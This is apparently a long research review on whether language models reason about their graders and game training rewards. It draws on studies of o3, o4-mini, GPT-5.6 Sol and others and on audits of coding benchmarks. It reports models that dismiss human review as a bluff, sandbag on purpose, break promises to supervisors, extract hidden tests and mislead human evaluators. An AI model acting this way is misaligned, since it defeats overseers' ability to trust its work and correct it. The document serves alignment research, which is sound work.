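Another version included a warning that a human would review the model's reasoning whenever it violated the user's instructions. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, often after reasoning that the warning was a bluff. In one excerpt, it supposed that the dataset was too large for anyone to review and that the developers had mentioned review "to scare but there is no actual human review". It was wrong in at least that case, since the researchers found the remark by reading its reasoning.

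The toy environment is an evaluation, so these choices didn't affect training reward. The researchers warn that the environment mainly measures which interpretation a checkpoint leans towards, because the model considers virtually every plausible interpretation several times.

One commenter argued that the setup works somewhat like an honesty test, because a schemer would probably avoid a hack that was so easy to catch. On this view, a model that followed the hint is probably close to a terminal training-gamer. One of the researchers replied that the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that its developers wanted the hack. The researcher added that developers rarely respond to this sort of misbehaviour with heavy retraining, so a schemer might reasonably take the risk, and concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

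The released o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hint less often. The same researcher expected that it resists largely because it recognises an alignment test, but had not yet checked this.

### Doing badly to please the grader

In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, seems to have changed some of its answers because it was mistaken about the grader. The researchers had trained it not to scheme and then gave it more capabilities training. Before the extra training, it deliberately underperformed in 0 of 600 samples of the question-and-answer test in which a high score has an unwelcome result. Afterwards, it did so in 14 of 600.

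In many of the 14 cases, the model thought about the purpose of the evaluation and how to pass it rather than about the question. It concluded that the developers wanted a low score, so it scored low. The model did not refer to the written principles behind its anti-scheming training in any of the 14 cases.

If the samples were independent and the extra training had made no difference, the chance of all 14 cases coming from the later model would be less than 1 in 10,000. The cause of the increase is less certain. The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they hadn't validated it thoroughly, and they think reasoning about grading is probably only part of the explanation.

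They called this behaviour "reward process sycophancy" and used a language model to identify it in the transcripts. On the question-and-answer test, it was about 12 percentage points more common after the extra training. The average increase across all their tests was smaller but statistically significant. The model had also shown the behaviour before the extra training, when it wrote in its reasoning on a survey that it would be scored for power-seeking and that it wanted to pass.

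If the classifier read the same 600 samples, a 12-point increase is about 73 additional cases. Only 14 samples underperformed, so most of the additional reasoning about graders did not end in a deliberately bad answer. Models seem to act on a false suspicion about a grader much less often than they think about graders.

Fourteen in 600 is 2.3%, close to the hypothetical 2% false suspicion rate used earlier. A training-gamer that made this mistake equally often on sound training tasks, and found the accepted answer on half of the flawed ones, would need about 45 flawed tasks in 1,000 to break even. But this test gives the model an explicit reason to do badly, which ordinary tasks don't, so the rate in training could be much lower.

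Models can also underperform on this test without misjudging the grader. The late o3 checkpoint deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples and the released model in 10.8%, while the share of samples with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the released model was at least partly trying to avoid consequences for its deployment or abilities. According to one of the researchers behind the toy environment, the late checkpoint instead often talked itself into misaligned actions by deciding that developers wanted to see enough "cunning".

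### Habits or beliefs about the grader

If these models are mostly acting out of habit, their mistakes are poor evidence of how well a training-gamer would guess.

The LessWrong author who distinguished "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" argued in 2026 that habits explain most of what goes wrong in everyday use. The author accepted that recent models pursue scores ruthlessly on tasks that look like tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so much in METR's tests that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. But the author used it almost every day for programming and had never noticed it cheating. Few people would pay for a model that treated every request as a graded test, because it would waste time looking for graders that didn't exist.

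On this view, the problems that remain in ordinary use, such as stock phrases and exaggerated claims of success, are leftovers from training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which both sides of the dispute cite, attributes such problems mainly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. This explanation fits both views, because poor grading could teach a model a fixed habit or teach it to work out what the grader rewards.

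Drawing on the experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), Schoen replied that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He added that the habit explanation was becoming a worse guide to how models behave. The critic said the main claim was that models behave differently in different contexts, and Schoen answered that this was much weaker than what the original post had seemed to claim.

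Schoen also doubts that everyday requests are so different from graded ones. He guesses that developers train conversational answers with a language model that grades them against written criteria, so some irritating stylistic habits may come from models trying to score well with that grader. He doesn't think this explains all bad behaviour.

He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. When reward or grading was salient, the resulting model behaved much like a terminal training-gamer and would take harmful or deceptive actions for a higher score. Without such cues, it seemed aligned. The critic's experience of good behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking that appears only when a task looks graded, and the critic expects something similar.

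Reading more transcripts may not resolve the disagreement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell directly from o3's reasoning why it took misaligned actions. The reasoning often went back and forth between interpretations, and several incompatible explanations could fit the same transcript.

### Reward during training

Nearly all of these mistakes come from evaluations outside training, so they can't show how much reward a model loses when it is wrong about the grader. Many of the tests also tempt the model to misbehave, which ordinary training tasks may not do. Written reasoning also omits some of what models take into account, and Anthropic found that its models did not always put their reasoning about being graded into words. Højmark and colleagues cite one measurement from training itself, in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in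 about 5% of sampled episodes. That measurement didn't cover whether the model's beliefs about the grader were correct.

The very low rate of successful reward hacking in o3's training environments over the same period doesn't settle the question either. A monitor might not count every gain on a flawed task as hacking, since a model that imitates Python's rounding and matches a wrong stored answer appears to have made an ordinary mistake. The rate also doesn't measure losses on sound tasks, because acting on a false suspicion and failing would not count as successful hacking.

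Schoen's impression is that by the end of training, reasoning about graders leads to higher reward. The models he discusses differ, and he doesn't give a figure for how much reward they lose by guessing wrong.

Comparing the average reward of attempts with and without this reasoning would not be enough to show whether it hurts performance. Researchers saw almost no such reasoning in o3 on very simple coding problems and a lot on harder ones, where any model fails more often. Attempts with the reasoning would therefore tend to earn less reward even if it had no effect.

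## What happens when a model is taught how it is graded

Researchers can test how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour by changing those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did this with pairs of copies of the same model. They trained one copy in each pair on documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the other on documents in which it rewards the opposite, then gave both the same tasks. A large difference in behaviour probably comes from what the copies learned about the grader, even if neither mentions it in its written reasoning.

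### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A language model first writes thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers set in a world where some claim about the grader is true. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict this text, as in pretraining. Each version of the world took about 4,600 documents. In one of them, a video script claims that solutions in a certain style pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The documents describe what earns reward but never show an AI acting on it, because the model could otherwise imitate that AI.

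Most of the planted beliefs concern coding style. One is about whether to build a list with an ordinary loop or a list comprehension, which does the same job in one line. Both are correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to please someone.

Early attempts gave misleading results because they described only one party's preference at a time. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation requiring comprehensions. The model inferred that leadership supported the regulation and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing and change its style to please them.

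To rule this out, the researchers made two parties disagree in each set of documents. For the grader and users, they measured

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users and close to zero if it ignores both. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against the invented EU law.

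### Models with known aims

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it was meant to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

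The version meant to please users did less well on the other three sets of tasks, slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its aim least thoroughly. Both explanations are plausible, but the result makes a small gap in the grader's favour weak evidence of a model's aim. Changes in the gap between versions of one model are more reliable evidence.

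Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, from another developer, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points. The planted documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that training on an exploitable grader made them more responsive to claims about graders in general.

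### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 training run described earlier. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed relatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

They also planted beliefs about honesty. In one coding task, the model needs an editing tool to finish the job, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task by any means.

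The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of samples when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over training. In a second test, where the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

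The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing left its behaviour roughly unchanged, possibly because it already expected finishing to be rewarded. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal.

In an excerpt the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure and that the task may be testing this. The reasoning then turns to the grader, which it says runs unit tests that will fail unless the checkpoint edits the code, and the checkpoint makes the promise and breaks it.

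The gap in coding style grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, even when the researchers counted only samples in which the model correctly recalled the planted preferences. The late checkpoint mentioned those preferences more often, which might otherwise have explained the larger gap. The check on correct recall relies on few samples, because the early checkpoint rarely mentioned the preferences.

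### What a false belief costs

The planted beliefs were deliberately false. Whether a false belief lowers reward depends on what the real grader checks. Hidden tests would give the same score to a loop and a comprehension, so a model could be wrong about which style the grader prefers without losing reward. A model with a false belief about how the grader treats honesty could lose the whole reward.

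The honesty rates can be turned into a hypothetical example. Suppose one grader gives 1 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it, and another does the opposite. If the checkpoints behaved under these graders as they did in the test, they would earn the following over 100 tasks:

| Checkpoint | What the grader rewards | Reward with a true belief | Reward with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
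| Early | Keeping the promise | 76 | 60 |
| Early | Breaking the promise | 40 | 24 |
| Late | Keeping the promise | 91 | 13 |
| Late | Breaking the promise | 87 | 9 |

A false belief about the grader lowers the early checkpoint's score by 16 units and the late checkpoint's by 78. The late checkpoint scores higher than the early one when its belief is true and lower when it is false. Responding more strongly to beliefs about the grader therefore helps a model only if those beliefs are accurate enough.

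A model with true beliefs about how it is graded may still not outscore a direct pursuer. If keeping the promise is the intended behaviour, a direct pursuer would always keep it. The late checkpoint's 9% rate of breaking the promise under a true belief then corresponds to the false suspicion rate, δ, in the earlier formula, and its 87% figure corresponds to the detection rate, d. At these rates, about 94 in 1,000 tasks would have to be flawed for the late checkpoint to match the direct pursuer. The early checkpoint, with rates of 24% and 40%, would need 375.

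These figures probably overstate the number of flawed tasks needed, since a model in training would get feedback on its mistakes. Some of the 9% may also come from samples in which the model didn't recall the documents, rather than from suspicion about the grader.

### When a model suspects a trap

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work than training on thousands of documents. Højmark and colleagues tried this with the same coding styles. Models often ignored the statement unless the prompt also asked them to think about each party's preferences. With that request, both the early and late o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader's preference, but neither consistently leaned further than the other.

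Some models treated the statement as a trap. In one excerpt, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wonders whether "this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". In another, a model decides to side with users because it thinks the real graders will reward that. A model that reasons this way is still trying to please a grader, but it doesn't believe the prompt's description of that grader.

Clear cases were rare in the o3 checkpoints and more common in GPT-5.5, though only when the preference appeared in the user's message. In that setting, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader on average, by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons that involved the grader. Adding a short tag that labelled the task "subtle_bug" reversed this, and the model leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

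Developers could help a training-gamer only so much by telling it how they grade, because the model might suspect a trap. If it doubted a true statement, it would lose reward that it could have earned by believing it. The same doubt would protect the model if the statement were false.

The models rarely expressed doubts about beliefs they had learned from documents. A search through about 80,000 samples found only one in which a model considered that the planted information might be fake. The search could detect only doubts that the models wrote down. The researchers expect that more capable models may recognise planted beliefs and stop acting on them.

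### Knowledge that a model doesn't use

A model can know a fact about its grader without using it. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer direct questions about the planted preferences but often didn't bring them up while working on a task. They changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent, but recall remained low on some tasks.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, studied this problem in older models. They trained versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They asked the models how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question in English. The prompt didn't mention German, and the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. To answer correctly, a model had to remember the description and act on it without writing out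 any reasoning.

The models failed when each description appeared repeatedly in the same words. They succeeded when the training data included many paraphrases, and larger models did better. They had partial success on prompts that identified the chatbot only by the company that made it, which required combining two facts.

A single published description of a grader might therefore have little effect on a model that can't reason before it answers. The same information repeated across papers, code and forum posts would be easier for it to use. Berglund and colleagues showed that models given descriptions from two sources learned to favour the more reliable source when recalling the descriptions, but did not show this for acting on them.

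The model also has to apply the information to itself, which Hubinger thought the language models of 2022 didn't do. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He has no reason to take it until he realises he might be Brad Pitt.

Looking for information about the grader can also lower a model's reward. When Højmark and colleagues asked Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model about one of its planted beliefs, 23 of 96 samples contained no usable answer. In these, the model typically tried to search a code repository or the web, although it had access to neither, and ended with an empty or malformed reply. The model had learned the answer from the documents, so a grader would have marked it down for a needless search. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary training, because it comes from one model that had learned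 to cheat, answering an unusual kind of question.

### Whether knowledge raises reward

These experiments show that knowledge about a grader changes what a model does. To show that this knowledge also raises reward, researchers would need to compare the model's scores from a real grader with those of a similar model that lacked the knowledge. The contrastive experiments don't make that comparison, because both copies have a belief about the grader and the researchers measure whose preference they follow rather than how much reward they earn.

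A closer case is a simple reinforcement learning experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They produced what they call a toy version of reward hacking, which relied on facts from documents rather than on instructions in the prompt. Knowing these facts let the model exploit a flaw in the reward, which is how a training-gamer gains in the earlier formula. The researchers built in the flaw themselves, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often knowledge would help in ordinary training.

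Two later studies also examine models that know about flawed rewards. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used documents to teach models what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the models then generalised to behave in line with those preferences, which is evidence that knowledge changes behaviour. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) is mainly relevant to what happens after exploitation. It found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in other situations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Neither finding shows how much extra reward the models gained from the knowledge itself.

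*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models in stages that would suit such a comparison. The models learn first from synthetic documents, then from ordinary examples of following instructions, and then from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers remove instruction examples that contain terms associated with reward hacking, so the middle stage is less likely to teach the models to cheat. Running the same later stages on a model that hadn't seen the documents would show what the documents add to reward.

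Beliefs learned from documents may also fail to have the effect that researchers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The researchers hoped that a model which saw hacking as acceptable would not become misaligned in other ways after learning to hack, but the model still did.

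Højmark and colleagues changed behaviour with about 20 million tokens of text per model, compared with 200 million in *Shallow Beliefs*. The two studies planted different kinds of belief, one about what a grader rewards and the other about whether exploiting it is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* also mixed its documents with ordinary text and put a marker in front of them. Højmark and colleagues left out both steps because they can make planted beliefs less prominent.

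The most direct evidence about reward comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed internal activation patterns that correspond to awareness of a grader, the model earned less reward on coding tasks from its training. The tests used environments where Anthropic considered the grader especially easy to exploit, and where the earlier formula would predict the largest gain from thinking about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the model represents more and less exploitable environments differently, a distinction that a training-gamer needs.

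Suppressing awareness of the grader had mostly superficial effects. It reduced certain habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, some of which Anthropic thought weren't clearly desirable. Anthropic also found that making the environments look more like everyday use could change some of the same habits while only modestly reducing awareness of the grader, so other causes must contribute.

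Suppressing the awareness also differs from training a model without it. Claude Fable 5 had learned these tasks while it could represent its grader, and some of its skills may depend on that ability. A model that never represented the grader might have found other ways to earn the same reward.

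## How much reward flawed grading offers

A training-gamer can beat a direct pursuer only where the grading is flawed, so its potential advantage depends heavily on the feedback error rate, ε. No audit described here covers the training tasks of a leading model. The closest substitutes are audits of public coding benchmarks, tests of how much models gain by departing from the intended target, and a few studies of smaller models' training.

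### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems based on real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Given a report, a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 often failed. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the cases.

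In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One problem is to write a tool that reads type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 flawed problems out of 138, or about 16% of the full 500. The rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because a flawed test is one reason a model might keep failing a problem. The other 362 problems could also have flaws, especially tests that accept wrong answers, since those make a problem easier to pass.

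OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews could have missed broken tasks that the filter did not flag.

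Both benchmarks are meant for comparing finished models, and training environments may have a different error rate. Developers have a strong reason to check training tasks carefully, because a model can learn bad habits from a flawed task. But they also need far more training tasks, so checking them all carefully takes a lot of work.

### Strict tests and lax tests

A test can be too strict and reject correct work, or too lax and accept wrong work. Only overly strict tests reduce the reward of a direct pursuer that can do the task.

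Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro seem to penalize correct solutions. Tests that check too little were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these from the flawed tasks leaves about 24% of tasks by either group's count, where the tests are too strict or the instructions omit or misstate something the tests require.

Even with an error rate of 24%, training-gamers gain only if they can guess the hidden requirement. A function name is much harder to guess than Python's rounding rule. If a training-gamer guessed correctly on 5% of these tasks, it would fall behind the direct pursuer once its false suspicion rate passed about 1.6%.

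Guessing how an answer will be graded can risk less reward in real coding tasks than in the rounding task, where the model has to choose between 2 and 3. One SWE-bench Verified problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. A model that fixes all three passes those tests, and would probably also pass tests that covered only the described bug. If a model wrongly suspects that the tests cover more than the description, the extra work takes time but doesn't necessarily reduce its reward.

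Models sometimes meet requirements that nobody told them about. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled that the real project had added a parameter called `edit_only` and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This looks like a training-gamer using knowledge of its grader, though a direct pursuer that remembered the project's history could easily have written the same code.

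Scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest the same thing. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must pass flawed tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Lax tests explain at most 4.1 of those 7.7 percentage points. The earlier formula gives the direct pursuer no reward on flawed tasks, which is too pessimistic if honest work sometimes passes them.

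Lax tests offer a training-gamer extra reward only when it can't do the task properly. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems. It succeeded on 22.4% of the problems, and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. How lax tests appear therefore depends on the model trying to get past them.

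Suppose 224 of 1,000 tasks have lax tests, as the 22.4% figure would suggest, and a model can solve 80% of those properly, which leaves about 45 that it fails. If it finds wrong solutions that pass the tests on half of these, it gains about 22 units of reward, roughly what it would lose from a 2% false suspicion rate over 1,000 mostly sound tasks. A model that can solve 95% properly gains only about 6. These figures overstate the training-gamer's lead over a direct pursuer, whose honest mistakes sometimes pass lax tests too.

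Doing the task is often the easiest way to pass. Rajan showed the attacking models part of the correct fix so that they would avoid it. When Rajan withheld that part from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of the 91 passing solutions were the correct fix, although the prompt asked for wrong ones.

### What exploiting the scoring is worth

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating:

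- If METR counted detected cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours.
- If it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The gap between 11.3 and 270 also overstates how much reward cheating earns. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model cheated assumes the model couldn't have finished the task honestly, which will sometimes be wrong. Passing a few more of the longest tasks can also raise a time horizon enormously while barely changing the average score.

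In some cases, the model could find out what the grader wanted instead of guessing. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. A training-gamer that can do this has a detection rate close to 1 and almost no false suspicions on those tasks. A general habit of searching for answers could produce some of this behaviour, but adapting an exploit to an unfamiliar test probably takes some reasoning about the grader. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

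NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. It notes that loopholes effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intended task. In one of its examples, the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced their performance by about 15%. A model could look up answers out of habit, without any belief about how it is graded.

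*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written specification. A model can pass only by departing from the intended task, so ε is 100% and the pass rate serves as the detection rate, d. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter algorithmic problems with one altered answer.

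These rates are high given that the instructions told models to stop and report a faulty test instead of working around it. Looser instructions raised them further. GPT-5 passed 92% of the short problems with contradictory tests under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

But the models could read the tests, and they got feedback on failed submissions. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on the altered SWE-bench problems fell almost to zero. The models were often willing to give a wrong answer when they could see it would pass, but they could hardly ever guess one. This fits the earlier point that a training-gamer can't gain reward from grading errors it can't predict.

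Habit could explain much of the result. A coding agent that has learned to keep editing until every test passes would depart from the specification without thinking about reward. When the researchers let models stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's rate of departures on the contradictory SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, which suggests that it often departed because it had no easy alternative. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

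Zhong and colleagues also asked other language models to spot the departures. These models caught 86% to 89% of them on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. By the earlier penalty formula, if a monitor catches 42% of attempts, a penalty of about 1.4 units cancels the average gain. Moderate penalties could therefore deter a training-gamer even when the monitor misses more than half of the attempts.

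### People and weaker models as graders

Human graders make mistakes that training can amplify. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on signals designed to predict human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten to judge a program. Training raised approval in all three experiments but barely improved accuracy.

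| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes, so carelessness alone does not explain their errors.

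Training rewarded the programming model when its code passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check programs. After training, some of its wrong programs also passed all of the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. The question-answering models became better at presenting evidence and arguments for wrong answers.

The models, which had about 7 billion parameters, could have learned a persuasive style through trial and error, without thinking about their evaluators. Training them on the correct answers instead made them more accurate and much less misleading, so the flaws in the training signal seem to have caused most of the problem.

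In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, some users gave flawed feedback, rating the assistant well when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to give them harmful advice and to behave normally with everyone else.

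At an error rate of 2%, the earlier break-even condition requires a model to be more than 49 times as likely to depart in a flawed case as in a sound one. The simulated model could do this because the notes it received described each user's character with words such as "gullible". It sometimes had slightly more trouble telling users apart when their differences were subtler.

The model learned this selective behaviour by repeatedly training on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. This requires a habit that depends on a cue, but no reasoning about ratings. When Williams and colleagues gave models a private space to reason, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever training had rewarded.

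Correcting the feedback had mixed results. In a booking task, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer. Their users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real users would give such ratings.

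An older experiment suggests that models don't always copy their graders' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, comparable to GPT-2. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct answers, even though reproducing the weaker model's errors would have matched its training data best.

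For example, if the weaker model were right 60% of the time and GPT-4 could reach 90%, GPT-4 would score about 75% after training on the weaker model's answers. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised the share of the gap between the two models that it recovered to nearly 80% on these tasks, which would mean a score of about 84% in the example. The stronger models in the study recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to human feedback.

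This is evidence that flawed labels don't automatically produce a model that simulates its grader. But Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be easier for future models, which will probably represent human behaviour well, whereas GPT-4 may not have been able to readily predict a weaker model's mistakes. The experiment also trained the model directly on labels instead of using reinforcement learning, so the model never had to find the rewarded answers itself.

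### Flawed tests during training

More recently, Rajan studied flawed tests in training by examining attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The researchers who trained it had kept only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan ran 873 attempts alongside the original fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case that the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and estimates across model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. The corresponding figures for two other open training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these judgments.

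These percentages are the closest available evidence about errors in training, but they are not estimates of ε. They cover wrong answers that earned reward but not correct answers that strict tests rejected, which are the cases where a direct pursuer loses reward. A direct pursuer that fixed the same bugs properly would usually have passed the same tests.

Some of the wrong fixes look like ordinary mistakes, such as one that stopped a login service from checking signatures. Others seem to depend on knowing the test, such as one that checked for the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a stored table. A general coding habit is unlikely to produce that fix unless the model first learns what the test will do.

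*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on weak and strong tests. Two copies of a small coding model were trained on the same 250 Python tasks. One was rewarded for passing about three tests per task, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the copies differed by only 0.20 points.

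Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, and judged just under half to be genuinely wrong. These wrong programs looked like honest attempts and were as common at the start of training as later on. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. Weak tests therefore gave a lot of reward to wrong programs without the model learning to exploit them. This doesn't give a training-gamer an advantage, because a direct pursuer that makes honest mistakes gets the same reward.

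Zhang could also predict fairly accurately, from samples of the untrained model's answers, which tasks would reward wrong programs. Developers could use such a check to repair tests before a model learns from them. But Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. A more capable model might find weaknesses that a small one would miss.

Other experiments have found larger effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which making half of the training graders too lenient reduced a model's true ability by 7 percentage points. It also cites an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks for agents, where leading models found ways to cheat on 323 (16%) from the task description alone. The audit shows that capable models can find flaws when asked to look for them, but a training-gamer would also have to judge when looking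 was worth the effort.
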